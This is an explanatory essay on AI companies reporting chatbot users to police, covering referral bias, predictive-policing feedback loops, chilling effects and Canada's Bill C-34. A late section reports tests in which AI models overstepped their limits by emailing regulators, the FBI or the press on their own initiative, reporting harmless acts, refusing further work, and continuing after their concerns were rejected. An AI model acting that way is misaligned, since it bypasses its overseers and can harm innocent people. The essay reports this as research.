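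In a chart reproduced by the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2022), 31% of LGBTQ+ students said that police had contacted them or another student they knew because of monitoring, compared with 19% of other students. According to an email from the Center for Democracy and Technology, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had revealed their sexual orientation or gender identity, or that of someone they knew, without consent.

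These figures are a much weaker measure of any one student's risk, because they include acquaintances. If each student knew about 20 others in the same group and the cases occurred at random, police contact with 1.8% of LGBTQ+ students and 1% of other students would produce the 31% and 19%. LGBTQ+ students also often know each other, so a single frightening incident at one school could appear in dozens of answers, which may explain part of the gap.

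However, at least some of the gap may come from the words that monitoring software searches for. Gaggle, the monitoring company, searched for words such as "gay" and "lesbian" until early 2023, according to the news site The 74. It had some reason to, since LGBTQ+ teenagers are more likely than others to attempt suicide and bullies use the same words. But students also use these words to describe themselves, so the software was bound to flag some students for saying they were gay or lesbian.

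Outing can hurt a student even if the alert is accurate. Suppose a girl writes that she wants to die because her parents would throw her out if they knew she was gay. She is in danger and an adult should help her, but if the school sends her parents the message, she could become homeless. OpenAI's policy of contacting the parents of suicidal teenagers carries the same risk unless its reviewers notice why the teenager is afraid. In the survey, 70% of LGBTQ+ students said schools should not share information about a student's sexuality or gender identity with anyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology found that only 39% were comfortable with police receiving monitoring data, compared with 54% of other students.

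Disabled and poorer students may also be at greater risk. According to Education Week (2023), special education teachers and teachers at schools with federal funding for low-income students were more likely to know of a student whom police had contacted after an alert. LAist reports that students with disabilities were more likely to say that monitoring had got them into trouble, sometimes because of how they reacted to a flag rather than what they had written. A student who panics or shouts when a principal questions him may look guilty to someone who doesn't know him. LA School Report says surveys suggest worse effects on Black and Hispanic students as well.

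These surveys can't separate biased software from differences in students' lives. Disabled students may write about suicide more often because more of them are in distress, in which case extra alerts could be a good thing. To find out, a school district would have to compare how many alerts were false in each group. The districts with the best public records of false alarms don't seem to have published them by group.

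Money affects who is monitored. In THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021), 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices, but only 16% reported it on students' own devices, so a student whose family can afford a laptop can more easily write in private. Similarly, a chatbot user with a powerful computer and some technical skill can run a downloadable model at home, where no company reads the conversation.

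### Who gets referred under Prevent

Human reviewers can add their own biases. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which labelers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. AI companies can train their reviewers and check their decisions, but they haven't published any results of such checks.

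Britain's Prevent program provides much better data on whom people report. Teachers, doctors, police officers and others refer someone to it if they fear that person could be drawn into terrorism. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) explains that specialist officers screen each referral and send the more serious cases to a local panel called Channel, which can offer voluntary help such as mentoring. Prevent referrals usually come from someone who has met the person, and they don't lead to a criminal record, so they should be better informed and less harmful than chatbot referrals.

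Most of these referrals don't lead to support within Prevent. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) counts 8,778 in the year to March 2025, of which Channel panels adopted 1,472, or 17%. Only 767 of those people are recorded as agreeing to take part. The other referrals weren't all mistakes. Of all the people referred, officers directed about half to services such as schools and doctors, and some were too dangerous for a voluntary program. But the Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) found that at least 65% of referrals of children by schools and colleges ended with the child going back to an education setting for support.

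The share adopted differed by ethnicity.

| Recorded ethnicity | Referrals | Adopted by Channel | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,747 | 611 | 22% |
| Asian | 798 | 135 | 17% |
| Black | 320 | 46 | 14% |
| Other | 338 | 47 | 14% |

Asian people made up 18% and Black people 8% of the referrals with a recorded ethnicity in the year to September 2025, about twice their shares of the population, according to Rights and Security International's *More autistic people referred to Prevent, new Home Office statistics indicate*. If people reported everyone at the same level of concern, one might expect panels to adopt similar shares of each group. Panels adopted lower shares of the Asian and Black people referred, which suggests that some people referred them on weaker evidence.

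This evidence has several limitations. The ethnicity field was blank for about half the referrals. Asian and Black people in England and Wales are younger on average than white people, and Prevent deals mostly with the young, so a comparison with the whole population exaggerates the gap. The panels could also be biased. Adoption rates are averages, which can differ even if everyone uses the same threshold for referral. If one group contains more obviously dangerous people, panels will adopt more of its referrals, even when the least worrying person referred from each group is equally worrying. Still, when a group gets more referrals and a smaller share of the people referred turn out to need the program, bias is a likely explanation.

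Rights and Security International, which campaigns against parts of Prevent, notes that 18% of Prevent referrals in the year to September 2025 concerned people with diagnosed or suspected autism, compared with about 1% to 3% of the general population. The true share may be lower, because about a third of these cases were unconfirmed in the Home Office's earlier figures. Autism is also diagnosed more often in boys and young men, who make up most of those referred. These points can explain only part of such a large gap. The group also reviewed the research and found no persuasive evidence that autism leads to violence.

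A teacher could easily mistake an autistic boy's intense interest in weapons or wars for a sign that he is planning violence, and a reviewer of his chatbot conversations could do so even more easily. The boy may ask hundreds of detailed questions about a single massacre, because a chatbot will keep answering after most people would have stopped. Those conversations would look like the long, escalating fixation that reviewers have good reason to fear. A teacher, unlike a reviewer, can ask the boy's parents whether he has been equally interested in other subjects, such as trains.

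Some referrals are hard to defend. *Sadiq Khan urged to probe Met referrals of babies to Prevent* (Cumiskey, 2026) reports 216 referrals of children aged three or under in nine years, 151 of them over "Islamist concerns." Police made more than half. The officers were presumably worried about the children's families, which can be a good reason to involve social workers but not to list a baby as a possible extremist. At about 24 a year, these referrals are a tiny part of Prevent.

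Prevent also shows why officials hesitate to raise the threshold. It had received three referrals about the teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, and had closed his case each time. It received 82% more referrals in January to March 2025, when his trial was in the news, than in the same months a year earlier. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that the program helps the people who receive support. It also found that panels are discussing more borderline cases and that different areas may decide them inconsistently. Prejudice can most easily affect decisions in borderline cases, because the evidence doesn't settle them.

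### When police respond

Even if a company refers everyone fairly, police may treat the people it names unequally. In *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force?*, Hoekstra and Sloan (2022) studied more than a million emergency calls in two US cities where dispatchers had little say over which officer went to which call. When sent to neighborhoods with more minority residents, white officers increased their use of force much more than minority officers did. They estimated that Black civilians were 55% more likely to experience force than they would have been if white officers had responded as minority officers did.

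This is better evidence than a simple comparison of arrest rates, because officers of different races were going to similar calls. It covers only two cities, and most of the calls weren't about threats. But if anything, a referral about violence gives officers more reason to arrive expecting trouble.

An arrest can also harm some people more than others. US jails send fingerprints to the federal government, which shares them with immigration authorities, so a mistaken arrest could lead to detention or deportation for someone who isn't a citizen. A single reporting threshold can therefore be too low for noncitizens, and for people in counties where police arrest before investigating, even if the company's software and reviewers treat everyone alike.

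### How police records reinforce themselves

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Critics mainly worry about a feedback loop in which the software sends police to a place, they find crime because they are there, and their new records lead the software to predict more crime there.

Suppose two neighborhoods, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, but police have patrolled North more in the past and have recorded 60 crimes there and 40 in South. They make 100 patrols a week, and each has a 10% chance of finding a crime. If they divide the patrols according to the records, North gets 60 patrols, which find 6 crimes, and South gets 40, which find 4. The totals are now 66 and 44, still a 60/40 split. Police could continue for years without learning that the two neighborhoods are equally safe.

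If the software sends every patrol to whichever neighborhood has the worse record, North gains 10 recorded crimes a week and South gains none. After ten weeks North has 160 recorded crimes and South has 40, so North seems to have four times as much crime.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested this idea on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly nonwhite, low-income areas as elsewhere, but health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading predictive policing company, on the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent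 them, its forecasts grew more skewed toward the same places over time.

PredPol replied that it doesn't forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This partly answers the criticism, since a burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but hardly anyone reports their own drug use. Critics had also asked whether the findings still applied when PredPol used crime reports and not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But reports of drug crime probably still depend heavily on where officers look.

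### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the argument mathematically, using an urn with red balls for one area and black balls for another. The mix of colors represents what police believe about where crime happens. Each day, police draw a ball at random, go to the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that color.

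If the two areas have equal crime, the mix of balls settles at a random proportion that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If 10% of visits to one area find a crime and 11% of visits to the other do, almost every patrol eventually goes to the second area, although a fair split, in proportion to those rates, would give it only 52%. This happens because each visit there adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to the other area, which makes the next visit there more likely.

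This result can take an extremely long time to appear. In the urn, the number of balls for the worse area grows roughly as the other area's number raised to the power of the ratio of their crime rates, here 11/10. Starting with ten balls of each color, police would typically need to record about 350 billion crimes before the worse area got 90% of the patrols. If the worse area had twice as much crime as the other, about 900 recorded crimes would be enough. The loop is therefore a serious problem when crime rates differ a lot, or when software always picks the worst-looking area, as in the earlier example. When the rates are nearly equal, the bigger danger is that an early mistake persists.

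Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because people can report crimes regardless of where the police are. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. The table shows its results for the same two areas, assuming that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen.

| Weight on crimes that residents report | Long-run share of patrols to the slightly worse area |
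|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Even a little independent evidence helps a lot. But if people in one area distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports will be skewed too.

Adjusting the data can also break the loop. In the first example, 60 patrols in North found 6 crimes and 40 in South found 4, so police found crime on 10% of patrols in both. Comparing those rates instead of the totals would show that the neighborhoods were alike. Ensign and colleagues proposed a similar correction that gives less weight to crimes found where police were already likely to be. This works only if some patrols still go to both neighborhoods.

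### Predictive policing in practice

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports the main field experiment, which ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received daily maps of 20 small areas to patrol. An algorithm chose the areas on randomly selected days and a human analyst chose them on the others. The officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen them.

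The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests roughly doubled inside the areas the algorithm chose, but more crime happened there. Arrests as a share of crimes were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

Two of the three researchers had founded PredPol, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. Still, the experiment compared the software with human analysts, who may have been biased themselves, so it can't establish that either was fair. It was also poorly suited to detecting a loop that builds up over years. It covered crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, and because the algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, any extra crimes police found on the algorithm's days could also appear in the records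 the analysts used.

The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, examined millions of crime forecasts that PredPol made for dozens of US police departments. The software tended to send police to areas with more Black, Latino and low-income residents, and often spared whiter and richer ones. PredPol's founders had argued that arrest rates for people of color were about the same whether software or human analysts chose the areas. Both findings can be true if the analysts were already choosing the same neighborhoods.

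In 2023, The Markup compared 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there, and fewer than 100 matched. The hit rate was below 0.5% partly because serious crime is rare on any single block during any single shift, and randomly chosen blocks might have done even worse. Still, officers who expected trouble at those locations were nearly always wrong.

Chicago's police made forecasts about people instead of places, which is closer to what a chatbot company does. Lum and Isaac describe how a commander went to the home of a 22-year-old Black man in 2013 to warn him against committing more crimes. He had no violent record and nobody had accused him of planning anything, but he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list," which relied on arrest data and location. The Verge reported in 2021 that people in his neighborhood suspected he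 was a police informant after the visits, and that he blamed the list for two later shootings that wounded him. Unlike him, a user who has typed a threat has done something that police can ask about, but the user's neighbors won't know why the police came either.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Flagging a written threat probably falls outside the ban, because the threat is something the user has done. A system that gave users a danger score based on their age, mood and interests would be much closer to what the law forbids. Amnesty International UK counted 32 British police forces that had used software to forecast where crime would happen and 11 that had used it to forecast who would offend. Its 2025 report, *Automated Racism*, called for a ban.

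### Could chatbot referrals create a loop?

A similar loop could develop at an AI company if the results of earlier referrals affected which users its staff suspected next. It is unclear whether this happens. Companies commonly use reviewers' decisions to train moderation software, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not explained in detail how they train the software that detects threats.

Suppose a company trains its software this way, and reviewers refer 2% of harmless flagged users who write in one dialect and 1% of those who write in another. The software then receives twice as many false examples of danger in the first dialect. It may start to treat the dialect itself as a warning sign and send reviewers even more of those conversations.

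Police could break this loop by telling the company which users turned out to be harmless, but they often don't. German federal police, for example, don't learn the outcomes of cases they pass on to local forces, so they couldn't tell a company even if it asked. After San Francisco police cleared the father Google had reported, Google still kept his account closed. If a company learns about arrests from news stories but never hears about the visits where police found nothing, it will overestimate how often it is right.

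A feedback loop could also form around one person. OpenAI's reviewers consider a user's past behavior, so an earlier false flag might make a new message look more serious. Police may also take a report more seriously if they have visited the address before. If a harmless man's first referral makes a second more likely, and officers think the second confirms the first, two weak reports could look like strong evidence even though both came from the same misunderstanding.

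Unlike police patrols, a chatbot company's software can scan every conversation, so monitoring some users doesn't leave others unmonitored. It also can't see a user's face, and it might well be fairer than the neighbors and teachers who report people now. But reviewers normally read only what the software flags, so they won't find out about the dangerous users it misses. Reading a small random sample of the other conversations would help, though it would expose more harmless people's private messages to strangers.

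Companies don't usually know a user's race or religion, and collecting that information just to check for bias would create new risks. A company could still learn a good deal by writing the same harmless joke, short story and serious threat in several dialects and languages, putting them all through its normal process, and counting how many of each its software flagged and its reviewers would have referred.

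## Do people stop asking for help when they know they may be reported?

Some people do, but the effect on chatbot users is probably small so far, because many of them don't know how their conversations can reach the police. The effect could grow as more arrests make the news. A man whose violent thoughts frighten him might keep them to himself if he expects to be reported, and miss a conversation that would have calmed him. A man who has already decided to kill someone might move to a chatbot that nobody monitors, and the company would lose its chance to report him.

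### The duty to warn

Therapists have faced this problem for fifty years. In 1969, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist had campus police detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. He stopped seeing the psychologist and killed Tarasoff that October. Nobody can know whether being detained made him quit therapy, but critics of reporting fear that many patients would quit if their therapists reported them.

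Her family's lawsuit led to the 1976 Tarasoff ruling, which gave therapists a duty to protect the person in danger by warning them, telling the police or doing whatever else the situation requires. Most states then adopted some version of the rule. Many require therapists to act, while others, including New York and Texas, allow them to break confidentiality but don't require it.

In a 1978 survey, 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60% felt that patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, cites both surveys but warns that therapists had reason to exaggerate because the duty exposed them to lawsuits.

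### Edwards's study of homicides

In the most alarming estimate, laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised a state's homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people a year (Edwards, 2014, *Doing Their Duty*). If that is right, such laws in every state would cause about 1,200 extra killings a year in a country of 300 million.

Because states adopted these laws in different years, Edwards could compare the change in a state's homicide rate after adoption with the change over the same years in states whose law stayed the same. The study's 2011 version used death certificates from 1981 to 2003 and adjusted for factors such as unemployment, drugs and police spending. The estimated effect was about 7 percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, which makes sense because the duty usually applies only if the therapist can identify the victim.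 The laws had no clear link to car theft, larceny or robbery, so their adoption probably wasn't just a sign of rising crime.

Still, 5% seems too large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were the same and all the extra killings came from this group, the laws must have increased its killings by half. Edwards argues that the relevant group is bigger, because it includes people who would have sought treatment if the law hadn't put them off. Even then, the laws must have had a huge effect on a fairly small number of people to produce a 5% increase.

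The timing of the laws also makes their effect hard to separate from that of crack cocaine. More than half of the mandatory laws on Edwards's list date from 1985 to 1991, when crack was driving up killings in many American cities, and good figures on crack use are scarce. But crack should have increased robberies too, and the study found no such pattern. Economists have since learned that the study's method can mislead when states adopt laws at different times and the effects grow over time, because it partly uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. The estimate therefore needs to be confirmed with newer methods.

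Edwards also did not observe what happened in therapy. Patients may have gone silent, or therapists may have turned dangerous patients away to avoid lawsuits. AI companies could similarly have their chatbots end any conversation about violence.

Laws that allowed therapists to warn but didn't require it had no statistically clear effect on homicides. American AI companies are in roughly the same position, since federal law permits but doesn't require them to report threats of violence. Taken at face value, the study is a better argument against requiring companies to report than against allowing them to. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI would in effect impose such a requirement. However, a user who reads that OpenAI calls the police may not care whether the law requires it to.

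Victims can also stop asking for help. Lippy and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 2,000 American survivors of partner violence about laws that require people such as doctors to report abuse. Over a third had avoided seeking help because of these laws, and most of those whose disclosure led to a report said the report made things worse. Survivors who were quickly rescued because of a report may have been less likely to answer. But a woman asking a chatbot whether to leave a man who has threatened to kill her might reasonably worry about what he would do if the police came.

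### Reading and searching after 2013

In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US government was collecting data from major internet companies, which allowed researchers to study how people react to learning that they may be watched. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tracked views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack." He excluded the article on Hamas from his main results because conflicts in Gaza had twice caused huge surges in its readership. Views of the other 47 had been rising before the revelations, but they fell by almost 25% immediately afterward and then kept declining.

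Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell that June, by about 15%, so fear of surveillance might explain the remaining 10 percentage points. The later decline is more doubtful. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the data covered only desktop computers, and readers were moving to phones. That shift would produce a slow decline like the one Penney found, but not the sudden drop in June.

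Google searches changed less. Marthews and Tucker studied 282 search terms in 11 countries, according to The Living Library's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, and Penney reports that they estimated a 5% fall in sensitive searches. In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), StatsChat interpreted their results as a small decrease in the United States but not elsewhere. Preibusch found in data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that people changed their behavior at once but the change "faded quickly."

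A randomized experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of other events. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a news article every three days for six weeks. Each article had a 70% chance of mentioning how organizations collect and use people's data. After reading one that did, people felt slightly less comfortable sharing their opinions online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They were also less comfortable searching for sensitive information and answering personal questions. But on two of these three measures, people who by chance received more of these articles over the six weeks weren't clearly less comfortable than people who received fewer. The articles seem to have caused a brief reaction more than a lasting change.

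Karpa (2026) found that reminding people in Kazakhstan of government surveillance increased self-censorship by 3.3 percentage points, but making them feel they had more privacy had no detectable effect. If chatbot users react the same way, a company that frightens them may struggle to win them back with reassurances.

These effects are mostly small, but the people in these studies weren't asking for help. A curious reader loses little by skipping an article about dirty bombs. Someone in distress has a much stronger reason to keep writing to an AI system, but also more to lose if the police come.

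### What chatbot users know

Many people turn to a chatbot because they don't want to tell a person. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, 33% had been afraid of being judged by other people, and 26% hadn't wanted to be a burden. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, found that users often avoided talking to people for fear of being judged or reported. They would have the same reason to avoid a chatbot if they thought its owner might report them.

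Few people seem to expect that a chatbot might report them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support, and found that participants wrongly believed the law protected their chats as it protects what patients tell a therapist. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, only 25% knew that police can subpoena chats. Yet 32% of the AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people such as close friends or doctors. DuckDuckGo offers a private chatbot, so it benefits from alarming people, but its figures are consistent with the interviews.

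People's willingness to confide now is weak evidence of what they would do if they understood the risk. There appears to be no published experiment comparing what chatbot users write after being told about police referrals with what other users write.

Even users who know they may be reported may forget or not care. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. OpenAI's referrals had been in the news since August 2025, but the Florida stalker still typed his plans into ChatGPT in early 2026. The woman who said she used AI like a "diary" was writing more than a year after that news.

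People with the most severe mental health problems may be the most easily deterred by the prospect of being reported. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for support. The more severe their condition, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis. Most were already receiving clinical care, so many had a professional to turn to if they stopped using a chatbot. The survey measured what people wanted, so it doesn't establish that they would stop asking for help.

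Some people want someone to step in, and this may have been true of some mass shooters who revealed their plans. The chance of being reported could give such a person a reason to type a threat.

### Moving to chatbots that nobody monitors

Some users may avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it, on a home computer. These users are hard to count because the model doesn't have to send anything to its developer.

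People have switched services over surveillance before. Festic and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that use of DuckDuckGo's search engine, which promises not to track people, rose significantly after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Switching requires no technical skill, because DuckDuckGo now offers anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If a user threatened someone there, the AI company might have no name or address to give the police, so they could be unable to act on a referral.

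If fear of being reported drives a would-be killer away from ChatGPT, the company loses what may be the only warning anyone would get. Supporters of reporting can answer that it is good to scare him away, because he loses a tool that might have helped him choose a weapon or plan a route. But a well-designed chatbot should refuse to help with that anyway, while a downloaded one may help, since users can remove its safeguards.

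The loss may be modest, because a careful planner might never have confided in a monitored chatbot. Most of the people companies have reported so far weren't careful, so referrals will tend to catch impulsive people, some of whom are very dangerous.

### When silence would outweigh the benefit

People often talk to chatbots as they would to a therapist, and OpenAI's chief executive has called for similar privacy, as Al-Sibai reports. But a therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, ask what a patient meant by a threat, and keep treating the patient afterward. An AI company has a much more limited relationship with its users, and it keeps a written record. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, companies can keep staff-reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them.

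Therapy is also probably better at preventing violence than a conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, and this affects how much silence a reporting policy can afford. Consider a group of people who would attack someone if they had nobody to talk to. Let *t* be the share of these attacks that talking prevents, and *s* the share of the remaining attacks that reporting prevents. People who go silent get neither benefit. If *d* is the share who go silent because of reporting, the policy reduces attacks only if

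d < s × (1 − t) / (1 − (1 − s) × (1 − t))

The table gives this limit for some hypothetical values.

| Attacks that talking prevents | Remaining attacks that reporting prevents | Share who can go silent before attacks increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 64% |
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |

If therapists prevent half of these attacks and chatbots prevent a tenth, therapists should worry far more than AI companies about discouraging people from talking. So reporting by AI companies could save lives even if Edwards is right about therapists. That would change if chatbots became very good at calming people, or if police could do little with the reports.

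Chatbots may also make some people worse. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year described more chatbot behavior that facilitated harm than other participants did. If talking to a chatbot makes someone more likely to attack, it is better if the fear of being reported keeps him from talking to it.

This calculation counts only attacks, and most of the people who might go silent would never attack anyone. Al-Sibai quotes a public defender who worries about criminal defense lawyers, since they often write about crimes. A much larger group is the million or more people a week who show signs of suicidal intent in ChatGPT. If fear of the police led even 1% of them to say less, that 1% would far outnumber the people OpenAI refers over violence. OpenAI's policy has been not to refer suicidal adults, but people who have only seen a headline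 about ChatGPT and the police may not know that. Some would talk to a friend or a doctor instead, but those who chose a chatbot because they didn't want to burden anyone might tell nobody.

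## Which rules would reduce mistaken and useless reports?

Useless reports are easier to reduce than mistaken ones. If companies had to include the information police need, many useless reports would probably disappear within months, as they did when the US Senate pressured companies over child-safety reports. Mistaken reports are harder to reduce because companies rarely learn which of their referrals named harmless people, and most rules that would prevent some of these referrals would also prevent some referrals of dangerous people. Canada may soon require companies to publish how often they notify the police, but its bill doesn't require anyone to count mistaken reports.

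### Should an AI model be able to contact the police itself?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, staff decide whether to refer a user to the police. An AI model that can send e-mail could bypass them, and in tests several models have tried to.

In May 2025, Anthropic described one such test in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. The model was working as an assistant at a simulated drug company and was instructed to "act boldly in service of your values." A simulated user had asked it a loosely related question when it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. Before the user could step in, Claude emailed the Food and Drug Administration and a federal inspector general, and copied a news outlet.

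Software that checked 414 test conversations with a Claude model found that in 58 of them (14%), the model took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. Not all of these actions were reports to outsiders. Three other Claude models took similar actions in 36 to 45 conversations each. Many of the tests were designed to provoke bad behavior, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. Anthropic says it has seen whistleblowing only in tests that gave Claude broad access to tools and special instructions to take initiative.

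The drug company's executives deserved to be reported, but a simulated vending machine business shows what a mistaken report might look like. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the business better on average than a human who tried the same task. In its shortest run, though, it treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the usual fee of $2 a day, Claude wrote to the FBI about an "ongoing cyber financial crime." It later claimed that $24 had been stolen and refused to do any more work, saying the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

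That model is long out of date, but later ones also reported things that were not crimes. In October 2025, Anthropic published results from Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test others in made-up situations. Each test gave a model a routine task, such as summarizing documents, with signs of wrongdoing hidden in a fictional company's files. Models sometimes tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

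How much the models blew the whistle depended heavily on how much independence their instructions gave them. On a scale where a higher score means more whistleblowing, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25. GPT-5's score fell below 0.05 when the testers took away its independence. A business that uses these models can therefore prevent many unwanted reports by changing a few sentences of its instructions.

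Newer models seem more restrained. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found that recent models did better on most measures, and that OpenAI's models rarely took drastic steps that nobody had asked for. But when the researchers made the tests more realistic, several models took less initiative, probably because they missed evidence that was now harder to find, rather than because they were more restrained.

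The behavior also hasn't disappeared. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a July study in which Claude raised concerns inside a simulated company. A simulated Anthropic chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. This is milder than e-mailing a regulator, since a person would still decide whether to report anything. But the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, called it "clearly an example of AI out of control," even if the motives were ethical.

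*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that weak laws make it important to protect, and perhaps require, whistleblowing by AI agents. The argument is strongest when the people who would review a report are the ones committing the crime. It is weaker for a chatbot user with a grudge, because an AI company's reviewers usually have no reason to protect him. But they might have a reason to protect the company. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's public relations team overruled its investigators.

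For now, the case against letting models report people is stronger. A model usually sees only some of the facts and can't phone anyone to check them. If it misreads a certain kind of document, it may make the same mistake in thousands of offices on the same day, whereas a careless human reviewer makes one mistake at a time.

Developers' guidelines mostly discourage models from reporting users on their own initiative. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) tells Claude to rule out unauthorized reports to outsiders for now, because its judgment isn't good enough and mistakes could be serious. Claude may still object or refuse to continue. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

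A person should therefore check anything a model flags as suspicious before it is reported. This rule costs little, but it doesn't prevent mistakes by the people who do the checking. For example, a Google employee reviewed the San Francisco father's photographs, and the company still reported him.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Public debate has mostly been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill would also regulate major chatbots, and two of its sections bear on reports to the police.

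Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to harm themselves, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available at that moment.

Showing the user a message with hotline numbers is a good response to doubtful cases because it doesn't require giving the user's name to anyone. If the software mistakes a novelist's scene for a threat, the message only briefly interrupts her work. Companies can therefore tolerate far more mistakes with these messages than with calls to the police. But a user who does want to kill someone can ignore the message, and one who is merely angry may stop confiding in the chatbot if it keeps giving him hotline numbers.

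Crisis services would also need more staff. Roughly 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal intent in ChatGPT each week. If 5% of them spoke to a counselor after an interruption, crisis lines worldwide would have 60,000 more conversations a week. The bill's chatbot duties require companies to send users to an available service, but not to pay for one.

Section 58 would require each company to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a safety plan that describes the criteria and processes, "if any," by which it decides whether to notify police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. A company that has notified police would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies it contacted and the circumstances of each case. Companies wouldn't have to notify anyone, so one could comply by stating that it has no criteria and made no reports.

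The company must publish the plan, but the public version must leave out the circumstances of the notifications and any other details about them that could prejudice a current or future criminal investigation. The public would normally still see the criteria and the total.

Those figures would be useful, since OpenAI now chooses what to publish and Anthropic publishes no total. But a total doesn't show how many referrals prevented an attack and how many frightened a harmless user, such as a novelist. Section 58 doesn't require figures on how many flags reviewers dismissed, how many reports police could use, or how many of the people reported turned out to be harmless. It does let the government require "any other information" through regulations, so ministers could add these figures without a new law. That would be one of the easiest improvements to make, although the police would have to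 supply some of the data.

Under the bill, a social network that removes an image because it suspects the image shows child sexual abuse, or is an intimate picture shared without consent, must tell the user who posted it, normally within 24 hours. The user can respond and later ask for the decision to be reconsidered. A chatbot user whom the company reports to the police has no equivalent rights. Immediate notice could warn a dangerous person that police are coming, but that risk is no reason to withhold notice from a user once police have cleared him.

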